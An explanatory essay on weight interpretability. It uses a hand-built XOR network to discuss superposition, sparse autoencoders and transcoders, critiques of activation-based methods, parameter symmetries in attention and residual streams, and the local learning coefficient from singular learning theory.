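# Weight interpretability: what it would mean to understand a neural network's weights

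## Weights and activations

Weight interpretability is the attempt to explain how a neural network works by explaining its weights, the numbers it learns during training. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse engineer trained networks into algorithms a person can follow. Most work in that field instead explains activations, the values a network computes from its weights and each input. Weights and activations are easy to confuse because both are stored as arrays of numbers. Working through a small network by hand shows the difference.

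### A network with nine weights

The network takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1. It should output 1 when exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise, a function known as exclusive-or or XOR. Between the inputs and the output y stand two hidden units, h₁ and h₂:

h₁ = max(0, 1·x₁ + 1·x₂ + 0)

h₂ = max(0, 1·x₁ + 1·x₂ − 1)

y = 1·h₁ − 2·h₂ + 0

The network is defined by nine numbers, six multipliers and three added constants. All nine are parameters. Engineers often call only the multipliers "weights" and call the constants "biases", but here "weight" covers both. These nine values were chosen by hand. Training would instead start from random values and, over many examples, adjust each one in the direction that reduced the error.

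| Input (x₁, x₂) | h₁ | h₂ | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The values under h₁ and h₂ are activations. They change from row to row, while the nine weights are the same in all four.

The nonlinearity, max(0, ·), passes positive values through and replaces negative ones with zero. Without it, the two layers reduce to a single weighted sum, y = 2 − x₁ − x₂, which gives 2 instead of 0 on the first row. No other choice of weights would make the network compute XOR, because a stack of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. *The XOR Problem*, a chapter of a university course, proves that a single layer cannot compute XOR and shows that one hidden layer is enough.

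To find out what a weight does, one can set it to zero and run the network again. Removing or shrinking part of a network to see what changes is called ablation. Ablating the −2 makes the output wrong only in the last row, where it becomes 2 instead of 0. In the other three rows h₂ is zero, so the value of this weight makes no difference. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) cites inactive units like this one as a reason to think that networks use only some of their weights on any given input. Weights can also go unused when the current activations have no component in the directions those weights read from.

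### Features, directions and superposition

The unit h₂ is positive exactly when both inputs are 1, so "both inputs are 1" is a feature, a property of the input that the network represents. In a language model, a feature might be "this text is Python code". Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition of a feature. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three definitions and lean towards the last, under which a feature is any property that a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron (a single unit) to. They admit that this definition is slightly circular.

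The activations of a layer with n units are a list of n numbers, which can be treated as a point in n-dimensional space. A feature usually corresponds to a direction in that space. A basis is a set of directions used as axes to give the point coordinates. In the last row of the table, the hidden layer is at (2, 1) in the basis of its two units, and a different basis would give the same point different coordinates. When a nonlinearity acts on each unit separately, the units are natural axes, and there is some reason to expect features to line up with them. Elhage and colleagues call such a basis privileged.

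Features often fail to line up even then, and the leading explanation is superposition. The network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to pass five features through a two-dimensional space and varied how often the features occurred. When the features were common, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in opposite pairs, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature present at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 along each neighbour. A later nonlinearity can filter out small false readings. If features are rare enough that two seldom occur together, the network gains more from representing extra features than it loses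 to interference between them.

A circuit is a set of units and the connections between them that together carry out one computation. The whole XOR network is one circuit, while a large model would contain a great many. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) presented the study of circuits as a way to find "meaningful algorithms in the weights of neural networks".

### Inside a language model

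A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Most current models are transformers, which alternate attention layers with MLP layers. Attention layers move information from one position in the text to another, and MLP layers are larger versions of the XOR network. Layers pass information to each other through the residual stream, a vector at each position that every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a crowded communication channel. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by about 100 to 1, which makes superposition hard to avoid.

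Researchers use two measures of how much an ablation has changed a language model. Cross-entropy loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text. Bushnaq and colleagues study a small model with a loss of 2.71, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 1 in 15 (as a geometric average). KL divergence measures how far an altered probability distribution q is from the original distribution p, and is the sum of p·log(p/q) over all possible tokens.

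An ablation can change a model's predictions substantially, as measured by KL divergence, and still lower its cross-entropy loss. Suppose a model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, and after an ablation gives the first 0.9 and the second 0.1. The KL divergence is 0.51, a substantial change. But if the first token is the correct one, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.11, which counts as an improvement. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) applies both measures to single weights. It uses KL divergence to find where in a text a weight matters, and the change in cross-entropy to measure how much the weight matters overall.

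Because inspecting units one at a time doesn't reveal features in superposition, researchers train auxiliary models to separate them. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a vector of activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary of directions. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many features at once. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) notes that the features a sparse autoencoder finds can be more interpretable than individual neurons. A transcoder is a wider, sparser substitute for a layer that learns to reproduce the layer's output from its input. Its functions differ in form from the layer's own, and Bushnaq and colleagues object that this makes its account of the layer hard to relate to the weights.

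### Weights as a compiled program

Researchers usually explain weights by comparing them to software. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata et al., 2021) likens them to compiled assembly instructions, the low-level code that a processor executes. Chris Olah, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, developed the comparison in more detail in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022). In his version, the weights correspond to the program's binary, the architecture to the machine that runs it, activations to the program's memory, and a neuron or feature direction to a variable.

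Olah points out that a line of code such as y = x + 5 means nothing until one knows what x and y stand for. Likewise, a weight describes how an earlier activation affects a later one, so one can understand the weight only by understanding both activations. In the XOR network, the weight −2 means little until one knows that h₂ represents "both inputs are 1". Olah therefore concludes that finding interpretable variables is arguably the central task of the field, and that the weights become readable once that is done.

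*Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, uses the comparison to argue for emphasizing weights instead. It likens explaining activations alone to studying a program's runtime variables without ever looking at its source code. Weights are closer to Olah's compiled binary, however, because they lack the names that programmers choose to help other people follow source code.

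Even the binary comparison fails in two places. A reverse engineer can look up each instruction in the processor's manual, where an instruction to compare two values differs from an instruction to jump to another line. Networks have no documented instruction set of that kind. The architecture specifies every multiplication, but every multiplier does the same thing: it scales a value and adds the result to a sum. Whatever is specific to a weight lies in its size and in what the units at its two ends represent, and training documents neither. (Size is a shaky guide in any case, since one can double the weights into h₂, change the −2 to −1 and get exactly the same outputs.)

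The comparison also fails because one weight can serve many operations. A shared subroutine in a program does the same job for each caller, but as Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out, the same weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each. The weight from x₁ to h₁ in the XOR network is a small example. When only x₁ is 1, it supplies the correct answer, and when both inputs are 1, it supplies half of a total that the −2 then cancels. Superposition makes the problem worse. If each of two units carries three features, the single weight between them links nine pairs of features, and adjusting it for one pair affects the other eight.

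### Why study weights, and why most researchers do not

A network's architecture and weights determine what it will compute on any given input, leaving aside any randomness in how it picks the next token. Activations recorded on a sample of text are evidence about that sample, but the weights are the same for every input, including those no one has thought to test. Bushnaq and colleagues want to use this to make precise edits to a model's algorithm and to predict how that algorithm will behave on data unlike the data used to study it.

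Olah gives a more basic reason, which is that nobody can understand a large network by going through its possible inputs. The model that Bushnaq and colleagues study accepts up to 512 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,277, so the number of full-length inputs alone has more than 2,400 digits. The model's weights, about 67 million of them, are a finite description of what it does on all of those inputs. People do eventually make sense of very large compiled programs, and Olah does not expect understanding the weights to be any easier.

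Researchers with a copy of a network can read all of its weights, which are the strengths of the connections between its neurons. Voss and colleagues contrast this with neuroscience, where mapping which neurons connect to which is a major undertaking and still leaves the strength of each connection unknown. Yet they found that, as of 2021, people rarely looked at weights beyond a network's first layer, whose inputs are the colours of an image.

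One reason is size. In the model that Bushnaq and colleagues study, the residual stream has 768 numbers at each position, while a single layer has about 7 million weights and all four layers have about 28 million. Weight space therefore has even more dimensions than activation space, which Neel Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, calls impossible to grasp without breaking it into parts.

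Activations are also much easier to match with examples than weights are. A researcher can run a model over a large body of text, record one neuron's value at every token, sort the results and read the passages with the highest values. If they are all about cricket, the researcher can test whether the neuron responds to cricket. A weight has the same value at every token, so its values can't be sorted this way. For a sample of weights, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim get a comparable list by running the model with and without each weight and collecting the passages where the model's predictions change most. This ablation method needs a further run over the text for each weight, while a single run yields the activations of every neuron in the model.

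The usual compromise, as Nanda describes it, is to break the activations into features first and then to read the weights as circuits connecting those features. Other researchers try to do without that first step, or without running the network at all. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) gives a language model another network's weights as text, with no means of running it, and calls the task "closer to reading a program than to observing a computation". Projects this different do not share one idea of what understandable weights would be. There are four in use, and the XOR network happens to satisfy them all:

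- **A connection between known units:** the −2 runs from "both inputs are 1" to the output and suppresses it.
- **A component used on few inputs:** the part of the network that passes through h₂ affects one input in four.
- **A single number with a describable use:** the −2 matters when both inputs are 1, and at no other time.
- **A premise from which one can derive behaviour:** the nine numbers prove that y never exceeds 1, even for inputs anywhere between 0 and 1.

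## What an explanation of activations leaves out

Most researchers break activations into features before they look at the weights, assuming that the network computes with the features they find. Researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, challenge that assumption in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*. They criticise any method that decomposes one layer's activations without using information about what the rest of the network does with them. Their main example is sparse autoencoders, but the argument also applies to reading single neurons and to principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most.

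The Apollo researchers distinguish features of the activations from features of the model. Features of the activations give the shortest description of the values recorded at a layer. Features of the model give the simplest graph of the whole network's computation, in which the features are points with few lines between them. They argue that decomposing a single layer finds features of the activations, which will often differ from the features of the model.

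Lee Sharkey gives an example in *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast. Someone who studies an image classifier's activations might find one group for cats standing in one position and another for cats standing in a different position. If the later layers treat both groups alike, the network has a single cat variable, and the difference in position is only a fact about the photographs.

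### Four cases

Apollo's simplest case is a network that computes some function of two numbers, x and y. All of the data happen to lie on a complicated curve, but the network treats x and y as unrelated. Suppose, for instance, that the curve is a spiral and the network adds x and y. Anyone who plots the activations will see a spiral and may think the network has learned it, but the weights, 1 and 1, don't encode it. Real data contain far more such regularities than a network of limited size could learn to use, and these carry over to the activations, which are transformed data. Explaining the activations in full could therefore be harder than explaining the network.

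In the next case the network does use the curve, but at a different level of detail. The curve runs through a ten-dimensional space, and a sparse autoencoder with 500 features covers it by giving each feature a short segment. The network uses 100 directions, which cover most of the curve more coarsely than the features do, but a few crucial stretches more finely. Both sets describe the same activations, and we can only tell which stretches are crucial by looking at the later layers. Curves like this occur in practice. The Apollo researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the input to the first layer of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, and found a family of features that cover such a curve and encode a token's position in the text.

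The third case concerns features that combine, where the sparsest description may not be the one the network uses. If a layer represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and later layers read colour and shape separately, a sparse autoencoder with four features will still learn one for each kind of object. Only one feature is then active at a time, whereas separate features for colour and shape would require two, and training penalises the extra active feature. The preference can reverse in larger spaces. If three features are typically active in each of two spaces, describing every combination takes nine active features, while describing the spaces separately takes six.

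A layer's activations don't determine how the network uses them, as a small example shows. Suppose a layer represents colour on one axis (blue is 0, red is 1) and shape on another (circle is 0, square is 1), so that the four kinds of object sit at the corners of a square. The next layer of one network might read each axis separately. The next layer of another might have a unit max(0, colour + shape − 1), which is positive only for red squares and has the same form as h₂ in the XOR network. The two networks have identical activations at the first of these layers and differ only in the next layer's weights.

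The last case is a layer that approximates x² with ten neurons. A layer like the one in the XOR network can only approximate the curve with straight segments. For example, with three neurons whose activations are max(0, x), max(0, x − 1) and max(0, x − 2), the weighted sum max(0, x) + 2 max(0, x − 1) + 2 max(0, x − 2) is 0, 1, 4 and 9 when x is 0, 1, 2 and 3. The rest of the network receives only this sum, so lowering the first activation by 2 and raising the second by 1 would change nothing downstream. The activations of ten neurons can vary in ten independent directions, but the next layer depends on only one of them. A method that uses only the activations has no basis for singling out that direction.

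If the layer computed only one function, inspecting its output weights would be enough to solve the problem. The Apollo researchers therefore imagine a larger layer in which 40,000 neurons compute 80,000 functions. Each function is spread over ten neurons, so the average neuron helps compute 20 functions. Decomposing this layer's activations would yield many directions that no later layer uses. Worse, these directions could look interpretable, because each would tend to be active when the network was working on a particular subtask.

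### Using the rest of the network

The obvious fix is to choose features by their effect on the rest of the network. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) did this by changing the training objective of a sparse autoencoder. A standard sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct a layer's activations. They instead replaced the activations with the reconstruction, ran the rest of the network, and trained the autoencoder to keep the KL divergence between the original and resulting predictions small.

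In the middle of GPT-2 small, an ordinary sparse autoencoder needed about 69 active features per token to limit the increase in the model's cross-entropy loss to roughly 0.145, while an end-to-end one needed about 28. Braun and colleagues also found a direction that the ordinary autoencoder represented faithfully even though it had little effect on the network's behaviour. We would expect both results if ordinary autoencoders use much of their capacity to represent structure in the data that the model barely uses.

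However, two end-to-end training runs that differed only in their random starting values learned quite different features, and the activations in later layers became very different from the original ones. The reconstructed activations led to the right predictions, but through different computations in those layers. Adding a penalty for errors in the later layers' activations largely fixed this. The resulting dictionary used about 37 active features per token, and separate runs learned similar features.

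Transcoders account for downstream computation differently, by learning to predict a layer's output from its input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) reports that circuits built from transcoders split neatly into a part that depends on the input and a part that is the same for every input. Someone studying weights would want the fixed part, but it comes from the transcoder's weights, and it is unclear how well those correspond to the network's own.

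Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) tested this in *Sparse Transformer*, using a model whose true units they knew. They trained a small language model on children's stories and built each MLP layer so that only 8 of its 8,192 neurons could be active at once, which made the layer's output a sum of 8 known vectors. They then tried to recover those vectors with a transcoder and a sparse autoencoder, each with 8,192 features of which 8 could be active. They measured the match by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The closest matches averaged 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the sparse autoencoder.

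So including the layer's input in training does help. But a cosine of 0.709 still corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. The test was also favourable, because the transcoder had the same form, width and sparsity as the layer it was imitating, which nobody can arrange for an ordinary model.

### The right output by a different mechanism

In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) thinks that researchers, himself included, underestimated how much changed when they moved to transcoders. A sparse autoencoder describes what a layer's activations contain. If its features make sense and account for the activations, that description is valid even if it is a poor basis for understanding the computation. A transcoder describes the computation itself, and different computations can give the same answers, as different sorting algorithms do. An explanation is mechanistically faithful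 if it describes how the network gets its output as well as what the output is.

His toy model is a layer that takes the absolute value of each of its inputs. Two neurons per input do this exactly, since |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x). Olah trained transcoders to imitate the layer on random inputs, and they recovered almost exactly these neurons. Then he made 5% of the training data copies of one point, p, which is 1 on the first three inputs and 0 on all the others. The transcoder now learned an extra feature:

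p · max(0, λ p·x − b)

Here λ and b are numbers that the transcoder learns. The feature responds to p and outputs p. The features for the first three inputs shifted and no longer activated on p. The original layer does not process p differently from other inputs, so the transcoder had memorised something that the layer had not.

The sparsity penalty led it to memorise p, because memorising p takes one active feature and handling it properly takes three. Olah found that memorisation depended on how often p was repeated multiplied by the strength of the sparsity penalty.

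The transcoder matches the layer on p but not on nearby inputs. Suppose λ is 1 and b is 2, so that the feature outputs p when the input is p. If the first input drops from 1 to 0.9, the layer outputs 0.9, 1 and 1, but the memorising feature outputs 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9 because it responds only to the sum of the inputs. Someone reading the transcoder as an explanation would conclude that the first input affects all three outputs, although in the layer it affects only the first.

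This kind of error is visible in the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. When Olah penalised differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and the layer's, the memorised feature disappeared, although some of the remaining features were still slightly off. He doesn't think the match should be perfect in real models. If a feature is spread over ten neurons that also serve other features, the Jacobian will contain nine small extra effects that are by-products of superposition and not worth modelling.

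He describes the exercise as preliminary, and a transcoder for a single layer can differ only so much from the layer's own computation, because it has to reproduce the layer's output after one nonlinearity. Similarly, a sorting algorithm that had to match another's memory after every step would end up as the same algorithm.

That limit weakens when one substitute covers several layers. A cross-layer transcoder has features that can write to the output of their own layer and of every later one. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests such a transcoder on a hand-built two-step network. The first layer computes a XOR b and c XOR d, and the second checks whether both are true. With a strong enough sparsity penalty, the transcoder reproduced every output without using any second-layer features, although the real network cannot produce the answer without its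 one second-layer neuron. The transcoder's first-layer features formed a lookup table that wrote the final answer directly. The usual penalties encourage this shortcut because letting an active feature write to one more layer adds far less to the penalty than activating another feature. The evidence that this also happens in language models is only preliminary, since nobody knows their true circuits.

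*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) directly measured how closely an ordinary transcoder's Jacobian matches that of the layer it imitates, using one layer of Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google. The cosine similarity was about 0.3. The transcoder features that closely matched single neurons also scored about 0.3 on their own, while all the others together scored about 0.05. The blurring that Olah expects from superposition might partly explain the low overall score, but it does not explain the split as easily. The split means that the features the transcoder adds beyond the neurons contribute almost nothing to matching how the layer responds to small changes in its input.

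### How far each case reaches

The x² case is evidence only against decomposing a layer in isolation. A transcoder learns from the layer's output, which contains the one direction that matters and none of the other nine. The Apollo researchers think an ordinary transcoder would probably succeed, though with difficulty, because it would have to combine many features to form x². One reader of their post suggested a simpler fix for the toy version, using the gradient of the output with respect to the hidden activations, which points along the output weights.

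The case of the 500 features can also be repaired, but less completely. End-to-end training penalizes distinctions that don't affect the predictions, and the drop from 69 active features to 28 suggests there were many of them. But this training doesn't guarantee that the features will match the network's own 100 directions. Another reader doubted that this matters much, because it can be useful to study a computation at more than one level of detail.

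The Apollo researchers agreed with a reader that ordinary transcoders also have the problems shown by the spiral and the coloured shapes. If a layer only rotates its input, a spiral in the input is still a spiral in the output, and a transcoder will describe it piece by piece. Training on the network's final output doesn't solve this either. When the network adds x and y, a dictionary with one feature for each short stretch of the spiral gives nearly the right sum for every point in the data. It needs only one active feature per point, while separate features for x and y would need two. Olah's memorised point is a smaller example of the same failure.

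Shabalin and Piotrowski may have found an example in real models too. They looked for transcoder features and neurons that detect 1,500 particular pairs of adjacent words. For about three quarters of the pairs, the selected transcoder feature responded most strongly to text containing the pair, while the selected neurons almost never did. Common word pairs are a regularity in the data, but Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the model itself represents them as units. They also found that a layer's most active neurons, after a simple trained correction, preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did, even though they reconstructed the layer's output less accurately. Some of what transcoders capture must therefore have little effect on what the model predicts.

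The spiral and the shapes count against choosing features by how sparsely they describe a sample of data, whether at one layer or several. None of the four cases counts against the idea of features itself. Apollo, for example, assumes that the model has its own features and objects that researchers are finding different ones. A researcher can check for this error by intervening, for instance by moving an activation off the spiral to see whether the network still adds x and y correctly. Testing a feature this way after finding it is easier than developing a method that finds only the right ones.

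How much the error matters depends on what the explanation is for. The reader who saw a use for several levels of detail argued that a sparse autoencoder may find the right underlying features and only divide them up differently from the model, in which case later layers could reveal the model's own division. The Apollo researchers replied that the same defence would work for raw neurons, which represent the activations without any error, and that working out the model's own division is the whole job. The reader answered that raw neurons are much harder to translate into human concepts, that most of the value of sparse autoencoders lies in this translation, and that "red square" and "red circle" together tell us everything that "red" would. The reader seems right about recognising whether something red is present, but Apollo has the better case about predicting what happens on unfamiliar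 inputs. A dictionary of four composites has no feature for a red triangle, while a network that reads colour separately can respond to its redness. The Apollo researchers accept that they have no conclusive argument, and point out that their title includes the words "may be".

### What weights leave out

An explanation of the weights alone leaves out what the inputs stand for, which has to come from data. Whether a computation is dangerous depends partly on this. A reader of the Apollo post objected that someone could know everything about the weights of a classifier that separates A from B and still have no idea whether it was safe, without knowing what A and B are. For example, the nine weights of the XOR network could control a staircase light with two switches or warn a pilot that two sensors disagree. The arithmetic is the same, but a mistake in the second case could kill people.

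The objection is weaker for language models, because a list shows which token each input and output stands for. A researcher can try to work inwards from those labels, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, mentions a tool that infers what features mean from the weights. The same reader conceded that a network which performs well will retain some information about its training data. But it retains only what helped with the task, and a token list does not show how people will use the model or what its answers will affect.

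The reader's other worry applies equally to weights and activations. An explanation of either describes what a model does, but it won't reveal that the model lacks a concept or value it ought to have unless someone already knows to look for it. The reader therefore thought people would still need to examine a model's outputs, however hard this becomes when the model is more capable than the people judging it.

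Most weight methods also depend on data in practice. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim ablate single weights to measure their importance on a chosen body of text. Other methods split weights into components. Sharkey explained on The Cognitive Revolution that a network may use quite different parts to recognise a cat and the Eiffel Tower, and that these methods aim to separate those parts. To find them, the methods estimate which parts the network needs for each input. If every red object in the sample is also square, the sample can't show whether the network needs one mechanism or two.

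A poor sample still does less damage here than to a transcoder. Training pushes the components to add up to the original weights. To the extent that they do, running all of them together reproduces the network's behaviour on every input, including inputs unlike any in the sample. Olah's transcoder, by contrast, stopped matching the layer as soon as the input moved away from p. Even components that add up correctly can divide the layer in the wrong places.

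## Why a single weight has no fixed meaning

Dividing weights into parts assumes that the weights themselves are a fixed thing to divide. But as rescaling the weights around h₂ in the XOR network showed, different weights can compute exactly the same function. The simplest case is a network with one input and one neuron:

f(x) = w₂ · max(0, w₁x)

A neuron that computes w₂·ReLU(w₁x) outputs 6x for positive x and 0 otherwise, whether (w₁, w₂) is (2, 3) or (6, 1). Multiplying w₁ by any positive number and dividing w₂ by the same number leaves the output unchanged, because scaling ReLU's input by a positive number scales its output by the same amount. For a given input, the output depends only on the product w₁w₂, which is 6 in both cases, and the sign of w₁, which determines whether the neuron responds to positive or negative inputs.

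*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys changes of this kind, known as parameter symmetries. Which symmetries a network has depends on its nonlinearity. With tanh in place of ReLU, rescaling no longer preserves the output, but flipping the signs of both weights does, since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z).

In an ordinary layer, one can also reorder the neurons without changing what the network computes, as long as their weights move with them. The number of possible orders for a layer of 3,072 neurons has more than 9,000 digits. Reordering does little harm to an explanation, because it changes where a weight is stored but not its value or its neighbours. However, there is no point comparing the 500th weight of one network with the 500th weight of another that started from different random values.

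### Attention

Attention layers allow much larger changes. Each layer contains several heads, and each head computes a score for how much information to move from one position in the text to another. It multiplies the residual stream x at the receiving position by a matrix W_Q to get a query, and the stream y at the source position by a matrix W_K to get a key. The score is the dot product of the two:

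score = (xW_Q)(yW_K)ᵀ = x W_Q W_Kᵀ yᵀ

Now take any invertible matrix M, and replace W_Q with W_Q M and W_K with W_K M⁻ᵀ, where M⁻ᵀ is the transpose of M's inverse. M and its inverse meet in the middle and cancel:

W_Q M (W_K M⁻ᵀ)ᵀ = W_Q M M⁻¹ W_Kᵀ = W_Q W_Kᵀ

Suppose the query is (1, 2) and the key is (3, 1), which gives a score of 5. If the rows of M are (1, 1) and (0, 1), the query becomes (1, 3) and the key becomes (2, 1). The score is still 5.

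For a head with 64 dimensions, M has 4,096 entries, and almost any values for them leave the head's output unchanged. The same kind of change can be made to the head's other two matrices, W_V and W_O, which determine what information the head moves. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) restates an earlier theorem that, apart from a negligible set of exceptional weights, these changes and reordering the heads are the only ways to change the weights without changing what the layer computes. So if two attention layers compute the same function, each head in one has a counterpart in the other with the same W_Q W_Kᵀ. The layer's behaviour determines that product but leaves the entries of W_Q and W_K almost completely open.

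Many current language models use rotary position encoding, which restricts M. The head groups the dimensions of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different rate for each pair. For tokens τ positions apart, this puts a rotation matrix R(τ) between W_Q and W_Kᵀ. M and its inverse can then cancel only if M commutes with R(τ) at every distance. Tran and colleagues show that this limits M to one scaled rotation per pair, which turns the query and key by the same angle and enlarges the query by the factor by which it shrinks the key. This leaves two free numbers per pair, or 64 for the whole head instead of 4,096. There is no rotation between W_V and W_O, so the choice of matrix there remains unrestricted.

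Even 64 free numbers can cause trouble. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, discuss KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding some of a model's stored keys. It chooses them by the cosine similarity between keys. Scaling the pairs by different factors changes the angles between keys, so KeyDiff could discard different tokens in two models that compute the same function. Yao and colleagues don't dispute that the method works, but they propose a measure of distance without this defect:

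d(k₁, k₂)² = (k₁ − k₂)ᵀ Ω (k₁ − k₂)

Here Ω is the average of qqᵀ over the queries the model produces, and d² is the mean squared change in the score when one key replaces the other. M changes queries and keys in ways that cancel, so d stays the same.

### Rotating the residual stream

The largest symmetry involves the whole model. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour. They set aside normalisation, which rescales the stream before each layer reads it. Whether their argument still holds with normalisation depends on the kind used.

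RMSNorm, a common kind, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries. Rotating (3, 4) to (5, 0) leaves its length at 5, so RMSNorm divides both versions by the same number. *ARO* (2026) builds on this observation to show that the rotation leaves the function exactly unchanged. (If the model also multiplies each dimension by a learned factor, one has to merge those factors into the next matrices first.)

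LayerNorm, an older kind of normalization, subtracts the mean of the entries before rescaling. This singles out the direction in which all entries are equal. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (2024) therefore allows only rotations that leave that direction fixed. In a stream with 768 dimensions, this restriction only reduces the number of independent angles from 294,528 to 293,761.

Any weight that reads from the residual stream is hard to interpret by itself. An entry of W_Q might connect dimension 200 of the stream to dimension 7 of the query, but both dimensions are arbitrary axes, so another model with the same behaviour would have a different number in that entry.

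### Preferred axes

Neurons are different, because the nonlinearity acts on each one separately. Applying ReLU to (1, −1) gives (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) clockwise by 45 degrees first gives (0, −1.41), which ReLU turns into (0, 0), and no later rotation can turn that back into (1, 0). *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) gives this as the reason why MLP layers allow reordering while attention layers allow rotation. *GaugeQuant* (2026), which uses rotations to make weights better suited to low-precision storage, faces the same obstacle, because the weights can't fully absorb a rotation of the neurons. A neuron is therefore a privileged axis in the sense introduced earlier, so "neuron 12" refers to a specific part of the computation, unlike "dimension 12 of the residual stream".

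Training can also favour particular axes even where the architecture doesn't. In plain gradient descent, rotating the axes rotates every update with them, so the choice of axes makes no difference. Language models usually learn with Adam or a similar optimiser, which divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of that weight's own gradient. On the first step, a gradient of (3, 4) gives an update along (1, 1), which isn't parallel to the gradient. If the axes are rotated so that the same gradient becomes (5, 0), the update lies along (1, 0), which is parallel to it. The course of training therefore depends on the axes, and the residual stream can end up with unusual values along some of them. A preferred basis in the stream is evidence about how the model was trained, but rotating the finished model would remove it without changing any output.

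### What an explanation can refer to

Yao and colleagues propose that if a change to the weights preserves the model's function but alters some quantity, that quantity belongs to the parameterisation (the particular way of writing the model down) and not to the model. By this rule, the product W_Q W_Kᵀ is a better object of explanation than W_Q or W_K alone. But its rows and columns still refer to axes of the residual stream, so rotating those axes changes it. Multiplying the product by the token embeddings on both sides gives a table with one entry for each pair of tokens, and no rotation can change those entries. Products of this kind are the usual starting point for reading circuits.

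Training returns one particular set of weights, and its properties are facts about that model, even if other weights would behave identically. Yao and colleagues agree, but they hold that a finding about these properties concerns those weights and the procedure that produced them. Anyone who wants to claim more has to show that the finding recurs across training runs. Someone auditing a single deployed model might accept that limit, but a difference between two sets of weights that behave identically can't explain any of that model's behaviour.

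Ablating a weight is more robust to rescaling than reading off its value. Setting w₁ to zero silences both the (2, 3) neuron and the (6, 1) neuron, since zero stays zero under rescaling. Ablation is not robust to rotation, because each entry of a rotated matrix is a mixture of entries from the original, and ablating one removes something different. Rotation also tends to fill in the zeros of a sparse matrix, so training a network to keep most of its weights at zero picks out a set of axes too.

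The alternative is to state and justify a choice of basis. The nonlinearity justifies using neurons, and the vocabulary justifies using tokens. Learned features and learned components of the weights are also choices of basis, but they need evidence. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* rewrites a one-layer transformer as connections between tokens, positions, transcoder features and outputs, none of which depend on the axes of the residual stream. The rewritten model still has more helpful connections than the original has parameters, so removing arbitrary axes is only the first requirement. The researchers suspect that a better basis would reduce the number of connections.

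### Degeneracy and the local learning coefficient

A network is degenerate when its weights can move in some direction without changing the loss. Zhao and colleagues attribute much of this degeneracy to symmetry, but some of it comes from the data. In the XOR network, h₂ is max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1). Replacing it with max(0, 1.1x₁ + 1.1x₂ − 1.2) leaves the network's output the same on all four inputs. On the input (1, 0.5), which isn't among the four, the network's output changes from 0.5 to 0.6, so the two networks compute different functions even though they have the same loss.

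Because of degeneracy, a network's best weights usually form a valley in parameter space and not a single point. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, measures how much room there is around a point in that valley. Take trained weights w* and a small tolerance ε. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is less than ε above the loss at w*. As ε shrinks towards zero,

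V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ

where c is a constant. (In some cases there is also a logarithmic factor.) The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient.

Suppose a network has two weights, a and b. If the loss is a² + b², the region within tolerance ε is a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. If the loss is a², then b is free to vary, the region is a strip of width 2√ε, and λ is 1/2. Cutting the tolerance by a factor of 100 shrinks the disc's area by a factor of 100 but the strip's by a factor of only 10. In general, a bowl-shaped minimum with d weights has λ = d/2, and each free direction lowers λ by 1/2. Directions that are flatter than a bowl but not completely flat lower it by less. For example, with one weight, a loss of a⁴ gives a λ of 1/4, while a² gives 1/2. The ReLU neuron at (2, 3) has two weights but a λ of only 1/2, because the weights can slide along the curve w₁w₂ = 6.

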